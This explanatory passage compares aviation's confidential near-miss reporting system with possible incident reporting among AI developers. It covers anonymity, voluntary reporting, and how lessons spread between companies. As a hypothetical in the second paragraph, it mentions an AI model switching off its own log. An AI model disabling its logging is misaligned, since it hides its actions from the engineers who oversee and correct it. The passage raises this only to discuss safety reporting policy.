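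Aviation deals with the fear of writing things down by protecting people who file reports. Since 1976 American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses and mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report involves an accident or a crime. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension.

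The system shares lessons between companies. If an engineer at one developer saw a model switch off its log, a similar system could warn engineers at every other developer within weeks, whereas a board-reporting rule would inform only that company's board. The system also protects the person who reports, and nobody has to decide first whether the finding is material. But it doesn't require anyone to act, and because reporting is voluntary, nobody can tell from the number of reports how common a problem is.

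Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but there are only about five leading AI developers, so a report detailed enough to be useful would often reveal which company it came from, and sometimes which team.
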